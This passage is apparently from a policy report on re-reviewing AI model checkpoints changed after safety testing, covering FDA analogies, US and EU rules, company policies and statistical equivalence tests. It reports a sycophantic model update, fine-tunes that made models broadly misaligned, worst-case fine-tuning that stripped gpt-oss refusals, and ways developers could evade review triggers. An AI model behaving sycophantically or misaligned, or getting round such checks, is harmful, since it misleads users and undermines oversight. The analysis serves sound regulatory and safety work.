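### Where the analogy fails

The FDA's rule on changes applies to a device that the manufacturer "currently has in commercial distribution" or is putting back on the market. While the agency reviews an improved heart monitor, hospitals can keep using the cleared one. In the June example, nobody outside the company and its testers has the model yet, so a new review would delay the first release. That gives the company a stronger reason to argue that its change is minor. But the delay would do less damage than it might in a hospital, because no user depends on the model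 yet.

#### No defined use

The flowchart applies only to devices with a medical purpose. The FDA restated this principle in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, where it wrote that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The agency would evaluate the finished product that reaches users, "not the foundation model standing alone". In December 2025, for example, it cleared an UpDoc product in which a language model performs a narrow function under a clinician's supervision.

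The developer of an open-weight model releases the foundation model by itself. Users choose the purpose, so a reviewer cannot easily tell when the intended use has changed. The reviewer must also consider people who mean to cause harm, while the FDA's examples concern patients and staff who use a device as intended.

If an update helps a device detect dangerous heart rhythms it used to miss, the FDA checks that the improvement is real and has no harmful side effects. But when an AI model gets better at finding security flaws, the improvement itself may be the hazard. A rule for AI would therefore have to treat gains in certain abilities as a reason for review, even when the developer can prove that the model has become better at everything it was meant to do.

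#### No recall and little monitoring

The FDA can tolerate some wrong decisions by manufacturers because companies can correct or withdraw their devices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks in a discussion paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for better monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat their benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for declining performance.

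Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Lenz (2026) is more doubtful in *Regulating a Moving Target*, noting that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

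The operator of a hosted AI model could offer a regulator something similar, but the publisher of open weights could not. An evaluator of open weights would therefore have to resolve more of the uncertainty before release, which is a reason to set a lower threshold for re-review than the FDA's.

A regulator that copied the FDA's reliance on self-assessment would also have to copy the duties that make those assessments checkable. Medical device manufacturers must follow quality rules, keep records of every design change and let investigators read them. Without similar duties for AI developers, a regulator could not check a developer's decision that a late change to a model was minor.

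#### Models inside medical devices

The FDA is unsure how to handle changing models. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, presents options ranging from letting manufacturers document changes internally to requiring permission before each one. Predetermined plans are one option for changes that manufacturers can anticipate. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

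A device may change without any action by its manufacturer. If a diagnostic product sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, that company can update the model at any time. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such updates. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including commitments to announce updates. Innolitics had earlier proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes.

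Lenz adds that the quality rules call for new checks when someone changes the design, but a generative AI product may change continuously or drift. Open weights are easier to control because a manufacturer that builds its device on a downloaded model can keep the same file for years and use its hash to confirm that it has not changed.

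## What do AI laws, bills and company policies say about changed models?

No American AI law lets a regulator keep a changed model off the market until the regulator has cleared it, as the FDA can with a significantly changed medical device. The state laws and the main federal bill require the developer to publish a report when it releases a changed model, but they largely let the developer judge whether the change is big enough to require a report. The European Union has stricter rules, but the strictest apply to finished products, not to weights.

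### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed U.S. proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take it up in September, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

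The bill covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later training. If a developer pretrained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then added 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the bill would cover the model.

#### Does a retrained checkpoint count?

Under the bill, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or one with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing a model weight and adding a new feature. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,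 or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The example about weights fits a company that has hosted a model for months and then releases its weights for download. The weights may be unchanged, but the company can no longer withdraw them, so the bill sensibly requires a new report.

A retrained checkpoint fits much less well. If a company has already published a model's weights, trains them for another week and uploads the result to the same page under the same licence, it is deploying a different model in the same way. A regulator could argue that a new ability is a "new feature", or that the three examples aren't exhaustive. It could also treat the retrained checkpoint as a new model, which would need a report anyway. That works for a large retraining, but the bill doesn't define "new", and a company could reasonably object that a week of refusal training had not produced a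 new model.

Other parts of the bill make the answer less clear. Its definition of a frontier model mentions "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which implies that retraining is a substantial modification. Another provision refers to "material changes to a frontier model" without defining them. The bill applies the term "material modification" only to the developer's framework, the document that describes how the company manages catastrophic risk, and not to retrained models. A large developer that significantly changes its framework has 30 days to publish a justification.

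The bill leaves the details to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days after enactment to issue criteria for both kinds of modification. The criteria must stay within the bill's definition. If they covered retraining, a developer could challenge them in court, where judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law after a 2024 Supreme Court decision. The duty to publish reports has no delayed start, so developers might have to apply the definition for up to six months without criteria.

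#### A report at release

In the invented June example, version D counts as new because the company deployed no version before 15 June. The bill does not count giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation as deployment. The company must therefore publish a report before or when it publishes the weights, and it doesn't need to decide whether its changes were substantial.

The report must include each assessment of catastrophic risk the company carried out on "such model" under its framework, with the results. The reviewers assessed A, but the bill has no rule for deciding whether A and D are the same model. It requires a release date but no hash or other identifier for the checkpoint the testers used. The bill also requires machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims", and a regulator could easily add a hash to that format.

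Developers have some reason not to present an earlier checkpoint's results as a later one's. A developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in the report or convey a false impression, and each day of a violation can cost up to $1 million. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A company could comply by disclosing that outsiders had tested an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI eventually did for o1. It would not have to test the later one.

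Nobody has to approve the report. Companies above a certain size must describe in their framework how they determine whether a model includes a substantial modification, and an outside auditor checks each year whether they have followed the framework. The developer therefore makes the first decision about each change, much as a device manufacturer does under the FDA's rules.

#### Extra checks on the largest companies

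The bill sets stricter rules for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire an independent verification organisation, an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor reports at least every six months on whether the company is managing catastrophic risk adequately. The Under Secretary can order an additional assessment at any time, including after a substantial modification.

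The assessor must also file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that a material change to a model has invalidated an earlier finding. Suppose the company in the June example were this large, and its assessor decided this on 10 June. The report would be due on 17 June, two days after the weights went online. The company would then have a week to tell the assessor what it planned to do and until 8 July to send its response to the government. This timetable may suit a hosted model, because the company can still change it in July.

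Only an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce would stop the release. The Secretary could suspend the deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also apply to versions made by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, quantisation, merging or pruning (removing some of the weights). That list would have helped define a substantial modification, but the drafters used it only for emergency orders.

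An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would have little effect on unrelated people who had already downloaded the weights.

### State laws

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". This wording fits a retrained checkpoint better than the federal bill's does, because it refers to changes in the model rather than in how the company deploys it.

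SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in its published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, and it must follow that framework. One company could use a capability test and another a compute threshold, and both could comply. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that changed a model after testing would be wise to disclose the change.

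California is still deciding how to implement the law, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond California.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether the model was an early or a late checkpoint. Later amendments removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's, which relies on published frameworks and reports.

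Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires large AI companies to have frameworks for reducing risk and undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). A yearly audit could reveal that a company carelessly swaps checkpoints after testing, but probably months after it had published the weights.

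The FRONTIER Act could undo much of this by stopping states from enforcing new obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law this clause targets. Congress would then replace California's "substantially modified version" with a definition that may not cover retraining at all.

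#### Evaluation by calendar in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate has combined California's approach with regular outside testing. Its base text, published by the Massachusetts Legislature, copies California's trigger almost word for word and also lets large developers describe how they determine that a model is substantially modified. The Massachusetts Senate's *Text of amendment (471)* (2026), which Senator Rush offered, adds two schedules. A large developer would have to:

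- publish a risk report and renew it at least every 180 days, describing any material changes in dangerous capabilities since the previous report
- engage an outside evaluator within 30 days of each report, with an independent evaluation at least once every 120 days

These evaluations might catch the combined effect of many small updates, and a developer couldn't avoid them by calling its changes minor. But changing a model doesn't bring the next evaluation forward. If evaluators finished with A on 1 June, the next evaluation might not be due until 29 September, when D would have been online for 106 days. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models, but these might not include the checkpoint the company is about to publish.

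The Massachusetts Senate passed its version of an economic development bill, now *Amendment S.3228* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026), on 24 July 2026. According to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026), the Senate text would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version has no AI provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July and have until 5 January 2027 to agree on a final text. They could still change the evaluation schedule or drop the AI provisions.

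### Voluntary federal testing

Executive Order 14409 lets developers offer the US government early access to their models. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the government can then have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners.

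The 30 days end before the release to partners, and the public release may come later. Z.ai gave partners GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the weights. An American company on a similar schedule could fix problems its partners found, and the government would have tested a version without those fixes. The order has no provision for changed models. The framework for carrying out the order might contain one, but the White House had still not published it in September.

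### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring or medical care, and for general-purpose models. It uses the word "modification" differently in each set of rules.

#### High-risk systems

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on the market that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

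The EU AI Act does not treat changes to a system that continues to learn as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The FDA's predetermined change control plans use the same idea, but the FDA reviews each plan, while many European providers assess their own systems.

Some systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. The provider must tell the assessor about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the assessor decides whether the change needs a new assessment. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring someone other than the developer to clear a changed version. The technical documentation must also state which version of the system it describes.

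These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay many of them until as late as December 2027. They apply to AI systems with an intended purpose. A company that only publishes weights has usually not built a high-risk system, so the duties would fall on a business that turned the weights into a product such as a hiring tool.

#### The one-third guideline

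The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. If someone other than the original developer modifies such a model, the European Commission has to decide whether that person becomes the provider of a new one. Its July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for the compute used in the modification, at one third of the compute used to train the original model.

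For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The fine-tuning runs that made small models broadly misaligned took at most 75 minutes on one chip. Even at 10^15 operations per second, such a run uses at most 4.5 × 10^18 operations, less than a 700,000th of the threshold. A larger model would need a longer run, but even a run a thousand times longer would fall far short of the threshold. When the Commission published the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the threshold.

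The guideline determines who is legally responsible for a modified model, not when the model must be tested again. It doesn't apply to the original developer's own late changes. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Versions A, B, C and D would all be one model, and the provider would have to keep the model's documentation up to date.

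#### The Code of Practice

The EU also has a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Signatories assess a model's risks before putting it on the market and send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable.

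Signatories must update the report when they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The code's examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, access to new tools, and more computation at the time of use. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must complete the update and a full new risk assessment before making the change available. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

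This is much stronger than the American reporting duties because the new assessment must come before release. But the signatory still decides whether a change requires one. OpenAI described the late training of o1 as incremental, and a signatory that took the same view of a change could publish the changed model without a new assessment.

The code also comes closest to identifying the files. The documentation form in its transparency chapter has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, and suggests a secure hash where the developer distributes files. The field applies only where such evidence is available, and nothing requires the risk report to cite the same hash. An official with both documents could therefore confirm which weights the company published and still not know which ones it tested. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this kind of documentation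 unless the model is among the most powerful.

### China

China's rules apply when a company such as Z.ai offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Under the interim measures of 2023, the provider of a service that could influence public opinion must put it through a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. If the filed information changes, the provider must update the filing within 10 working days.

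The filing process's technical requirements, first issued in 2024, also oblige the provider to repeat the security assessment after important updates to the model. The provider organises this assessment itself. Neither rule requires the provider to renew its filing before every model update, though local officials may expect more than the written text does.

The 2023 measures exempt the development of models that are not offered to the public in China as a service. It is hard to say whether rules about services cover publishing weights on a foreign hosting site. A filing for Z.ai's chatbot also would not show that the company had published the same checkpoint.

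### Company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy on when they test models for catastrophic risks. All three companies began with numerical triggers for repeating the tests and measured progress in "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

| Company | Earlier numerical trigger | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | Risk reports every three to six months, with an added discussion for a significantly more capable model (February 2026) |
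| OpenAI | More than twice the effective compute (2023) | Major changes in deployment, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (September 2025) |

None of the old numbers would have triggered a re-evaluation after the week of refusal training in the June example. The newer wording might have, if the company had noticed an increase in capability. Anthropic's remaining number is an interval between reports, so it has the same weakness as the Massachusetts schedule.

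OpenAI's trigger for incremental updates is an unexpected capability gain, which a developer can detect only by testing. A company can screen every candidate with inexpensive automated tests, so whether an update meets the trigger depends on what those tests measure. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably not have met a trigger based on dangerous capabilities, because its fault was in how the model treated users.

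The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, seems to have borrowed from OpenAI's April 2025 framework. The framework calls for reassessing an existing model after a significant change in deployment conditions, and its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant new features. The bill gives the same three examples in the same order, but it has no equivalent of OpenAI's next item, on incremental updates, which covers retrained checkpoints. That would explain why the bill's definition fits retrained checkpoints so poorly.

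These policies are voluntary, and all three companies have rewritten theirs. But once a large developer adopts its policy as its framework under California's SB 53, it has to comply with the published version and explain any material change.

### How the rules compare

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Who decides | What must follow | Exact checkpoint identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
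| FRONTIER Act | Pending | New model or significant change in deployment | Developer, using federal criteria | Public report by the time of release | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | New or substantially modified model | Developer | Public report by the time of release | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, effective January 2027 | Close to California's | Developer | Close to California's | No |
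| Illinois law | Enacted | Calendar | Set by law | Yearly independent audit | Not through the audit |
| Massachusetts Senate text | Pending | As in California, plus a calendar | Developer for reports, the calendar for tests | Public report and outside evaluation | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Developer offers a model with advanced hacking abilities | Developer and the National Security Agency | Government access for up to 30 days | No |
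| EU rules for high-risk systems | Enacted, with a proposed delay | Unplanned change to compliance or purpose | Provider, or sometimes a notified body | New conformity assessment | By version |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Change that undermines the risk justification, or six months | Developer | New risk assessment before release | By hash where available, but not in the risk report |
| Chinese filing rules | In force | Changed filing details or important update | Provider | Updated filing and repeated self-assessment | No |
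| Company policies | Voluntary | Mostly gains in capability | Developer | Further tests or a new report | No |

If the company in the June example were a large Californian developer, it could lawfully publish D on 15 June. SB 53 would require it to publish a report that day with a summary of its risk assessments, and it could use the results for A if it did not mislead readers about which version was tested. If the company had also signed the European code, it would first have to conclude that its risk assessment still held for D. No public official would have to compare the files or agree with that conclusion before the company published D.

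## Which late changes should require a new review?

Existing rules mostly let the developer decide whether a late change matters. A clearance system would need a trigger, a stated condition that sends a changed model back for review. The table shows how six possible triggers would apply to the three changes made after A was cleared in the June example. Each column covers one change by itself.

| Trigger | B, refusal fine-tune | C, quantisation | D, template correction |
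|---|---|---|---|
| Any changed bit | Review | Review | Review |
| Training compute | No review | No review | No review |
| Distance between weights | Probably no review | Probably review | No review |
| Purpose of the change | No review if safety fixes are exempt | Depends on whether saving memory counts as harmless | No review if bug fixes are exempt |
| Measured behaviour | Depends on the results | Depends on the results | Depends on the results |
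| Claims behind the clearance | Depends on the claims | Depends on the claims | Depends on the claims |

### Triggers based on the change itself

#### Any changed bit

The strictest trigger would require a new review for any mismatch with the cleared manifest. This rule requires no judgement and catches every altered file. A developer could still get around it by leaving a file out of the manifest, or by including code that downloads something new after release.

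Requiring a new review whenever any bit changes would cause many false alarms. A corrected spelling mistake would count as much as a month of retraining, so developers would stop fixing small faults and reviewers would have many trivial cases to handle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that badly set thresholds can encourage auditors to produce many low-quality audits. A changed bit justifies updating the record but does not, by itself, justify repeating weeks of testing.

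#### Training compute

A compute trigger would require review once the developer had used more than a set amount of computation on further training. Developers already log their compute and can estimate it before a run starts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends compute as an initial filter for deciding which models need scrutiny, although it calls compute a very imperfect proxy for risk.

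Compute is an even worse proxy for the risk of late changes. Training Claude on 30 million tokens of test-like dilemmas changed its behaviour only modestly, while Morris and colleagues raised a model's maths scores by about ten points by training just 13 parameters. Quantisation and template edits involve no training, so C and D would avoid a new review under a compute threshold, whatever their effects. B would also avoid one if the threshold were designed for large training runs.

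A rule could count all training since clearance, so that a developer couldn't avoid review by splitting one long run into several short ones. It would be harder to stop a developer from using the compute elsewhere, for example by having a second model write excellent training data and then briefly fine-tuning the cleared model on it.

A numerical trigger also gives little protection if the developer can remove it. Anthropic used to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, but its new policy dropped that trigger. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how AI companies edit their safety policies, found that Anthropic's announcement of the new policy gave the new schedule for risk reports but didn't mention the trigger's removal.

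#### Distance between weights

A reviewer who has both sets of weights can calculate how far apart they are:

d = ‖θ_new − θ_A‖ / ‖θ_A‖

θ_A is the list of all the cleared weights and θ_new is the list of changed ones. The double bars mean the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If d is 0.01, the weights have moved by 1% of their overall size.

Calculating the distance between the original and changed weights is objective and needs no test questions, but it doesn't show which way the model's behaviour changed. Kaya's real and mirrored four-bit models were equally far from the original, yet they changed its behaviour in opposite directions. The distance can also be large when behaviour hasn't changed at all. For example, if a developer reorders a neural network's internal units together with their connections, the weights look very different but the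 model gives the same answers.

A developer could evade this trigger by adding a training penalty that keeps the weights close to the cleared ones. A light refusal fine-tune like B might stay under the limit even without that penalty. Four-bit rounding moves almost every weight, so C would probably exceed the limit. D's template correction doesn't change the weights, so its distance is zero.

#### Purpose of the change

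Reviewers could instead sort changes by what the developer is trying to achieve, exempting bug fixes and safety fixes but reviewing new features. They could do this before any testing, so helpful repairs would go through quickly. The FDA does something similar for changes that only strengthen a device's cybersecurity, but the manufacturer must first establish that the change has no other effect.

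That condition is very hard to meet for a language model. OpenAI's aims for its GPT-4o update sounded harmless, yet the update made the model sycophantic. This trigger is also the easiest to game, because a developer can describe almost any fine-tune as a safety improvement. For example, a developer could add a few hundred refusals to a large programming dataset and call the whole run a safety patch.

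### Measured differences in behaviour

A behavioural trigger requires a new review if the changed model's results on a set of tests differ from the cleared model's by more than a stated amount. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) propose this for hosted models in *Silent Updates*. They object that terms such as "material change" rarely come with clear thresholds, and would instead set limits on shifts in capability scores, refusals and general behaviour, though the numbers they give are only illustrative.

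This approach has the advantage of measuring a change's effects. It would exempt the reordered network from a new review but require one for a small adapter that made a model misaligned. However, it can only detect what the tests cover, and Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found two ways a reasonable test can miss a real change.

Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Training on the harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to fulfil harmful requests. A single overall score would not have shown this, because the change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour.

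One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained on sound advice even when 75% of its training data was harmful, and its behavior changed only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Users of a model like GLM-5.3 can turn its reasoning down, so a reviewer who tested only the default setting could clear a change that those users would notice.

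False alarms can come from chance. If a reviewer runs 20 independent tests and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The software library *evalci* (2026) automatically applies standard corrections for this problem. Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference between them should be close to zero, and its size shows how much noise to expect.

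Scoring can also create differences between versions. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting final answers from a model's replies, and the model's score on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Reviewers therefore have to score both versions with the same software.

Developers could game a behavioural trigger by training on the tests. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders a private set, but they expect this to reduce the problem, not eliminate it.

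In the June example, B should produce a difference, since the company made it to change the model's refusals. A sensible rule would specify the direction of the change, allowing more refusals of harmful requests but not fewer refusals or a gain in hacking ability. C and D may or may not produce a difference, and the reviewer would have to test them to find out.

### How many prompts does a comparison need?

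Small tests often miss changes that matter. Suppose that A fails 5% of a set of safety prompts, and that the changed version would fail 8% if one could test it on an unlimited number of similar prompts. The number of prompts needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Using 1.96 limits the false-alarm risk to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.08, the test needs about 1,060 prompts per version.

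With only 200 prompts per version, the test would find a statistically significant difference less than a quarter of the time. A typical result would be 10 failures for A and 16 for the changed version, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1.8 to +7.8 percentage points for the difference in failure rate. The developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the failure rate might have risen by more than seven points. A smaller test is more likely to produce this result, so a rule that accepted it would reward developers for testing less.

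#### Equivalence tests

A developer who wants to show that two versions behave alike needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that they differ too much. It works as follows:

1. Before testing, the reviewer sets a margin, m, for the largest acceptable difference.
2. Both versions answer the same prompts.
3. The reviewer calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference in failure rates.
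4. The versions count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −m and +m.

In the example with 200 prompts, the 90% interval runs from about −1 to +7 points. This extends beyond the two-point margin, so the developer has not established equivalence and has to collect more data or accept a review.

Singh calculates the required number of prompts as

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p_d / m²

where p_d is the share of prompts on which one version succeeds and the other fails. Across 1,707 comparisons, mostly between quantised models and their originals, the median share was 12%. At that rate, a margin of two points requires at least 1,855 prompts and a margin of one point four times as many. These figures assume that the true difference is zero. If it is one point and the margin is two, the test needs about 7,400 prompts.

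Giving both versions the same prompts helps because some prompts are hard for any model, and these differences in difficulty then cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 questions and two models that score around 50%. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance, while a paired one needs only about 8. Averaging several answers to each question lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

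Published claims about quantised models rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance. Two models can also have the same average score but answer individual questions differently. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A reviewer should therefore compare results by type of harm, because a compressed model could produce fewer rude jokes but more instructions for making weapons while its average stays the same.

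#### Choosing the margin

A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to ignore. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models inside different scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work on a task. One scaffold had a statistically significant effect on the safety results, but the change stayed within a margin of two points, which the researchers considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

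A margin of two percentage points is too wide for rare and serious failures. If a model helps with 0.5% of requests for weapons advice, a two-point rise multiplies that rate by five. Reviewers would need much narrower margins for such requests, and therefore far more prompts. There may not be enough good prompts, in which case human experts have to try to extract dangerous help from both versions and compare what they get.

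#### Ten small changes

Suppose a model has a 5% failure rate and its developer makes ten late changes, each of which raises that rate by one percentage point. If reviewers compare each version only with the previous one and allow an increase of two points, every change can pass even though the failure rate ends up at 15%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade other models' answers, likewise notes that its own equivalence results put no limit on how much small changes can add up over time.

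Comparing new versions with the cleared checkpoint, A, as medical device manufacturers do under the FDA's system, solves this problem. The first new version is one point away from A, the second is two points away, and the third exceeds the margin. Reviewers have to keep a copy of A to run both versions under the same conditions, including on new prompts. They only have to test the version that the developer wants to publish, not the nine in between.

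### The claims on which clearance rested

A change matters most when it could invalidate one of the reviewers' reasons for clearing the model. A claim-based trigger would require the reviewers to write down those reasons and the conditions under which each would stop holding. Anyone who later changed the model would check the change against that list.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice contains a version of this idea. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code's safety rules, a company's risk report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for releasing the model would no longer hold, though the company writes the list itself.

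#### Worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss-120b is an example of such a claim. Most developers of open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that attackers can fine-tune the released version, so they fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b themselves and measured how dangerous it became. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

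First they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in two fields:

- In biology, the model learned to use a web browser and studied specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols into which another AI model had inserted errors for it to find.
- In hacking, it practised on 264 exercises in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string of text.

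The biology training helped considerably. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology benchmarks but did worse on the others. The hacking training helped little, and no model solved anything in simulated computer networks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, its label for models that could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level even after this training.

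If a clearance rested on this result, a refusal patch like B would matter little, because the claim did not depend on refusals, which Wallace and colleagues had trained away. Late training on new laboratory protocols would matter a great deal, even if the model still refused every dangerous request, because it could give anyone who downloaded the model knowledge that the imagined attacker lacked.

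METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. A developer that added extensive biology training after clearance would itself create a similar situation.

Wallace and colleagues ran all their tests on a near-final checkpoint, which they say had similar capabilities to the released model. This mismatch is less worrying than the one with o1, because the study already allowed for substantial further training. It would still matter if the last changes had added knowledge that the tested checkpoint lacked. The researchers also warn that they might have underestimated the worst case, since their training sets were small and their tools simple.

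#### Clearance based on safeguards or filtered data

A company might instead argue that ordinary users of the unmodified model will rarely get dangerous help. All three changes in the June example could affect this claim. B alters refusals directly, four-bit quantisation shifted them in two of Kaya's three models, and a template correction changes the text before every answer. Training on harmless school maths could too, since such training has weakened refusals in other models.

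A model could also be cleared because hazardous material was filtered out of its training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The halving seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well at biology as one would expect from o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that reduction. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that filtering has limited the model's abilities before accepting it as a reason for clearance. If filtering has limited them, any dataset added late needs the same filter, and merging the model with a checkpoint trained on unfiltered data would undermine that reason for clearance.

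The next table shows how the response could depend on the claim. It is a proposal and does not describe any existing law.

| Late change | Clearance rested on low capability after hostile fine-tuning | Clearance rested on refusals | Clearance rested on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, refusal fine-tune | Brief capability check | Thorough refusal tests | Screen the new training data |
| C, quantisation | Brief capability check | Thorough refusal tests | Brief capability check |
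| D, template correction | Check whether the old fault lowered A's scores | Thorough refusal tests | Brief capability check |
| Training on new laboratory protocols | Full review | Full review | Full review |

#### Weaknesses of the claim-based trigger

A developer acting in good faith can fail to see that a change affects a claim. Few people would have predicted, for example, that the chemistry answers used by Zhang and colleagues would make models broadly misaligned. Some faults also aren't covered by any claim. The reviewers of GPT-4o would probably not have listed "the model does not flatter users" among their reasons for clearance.

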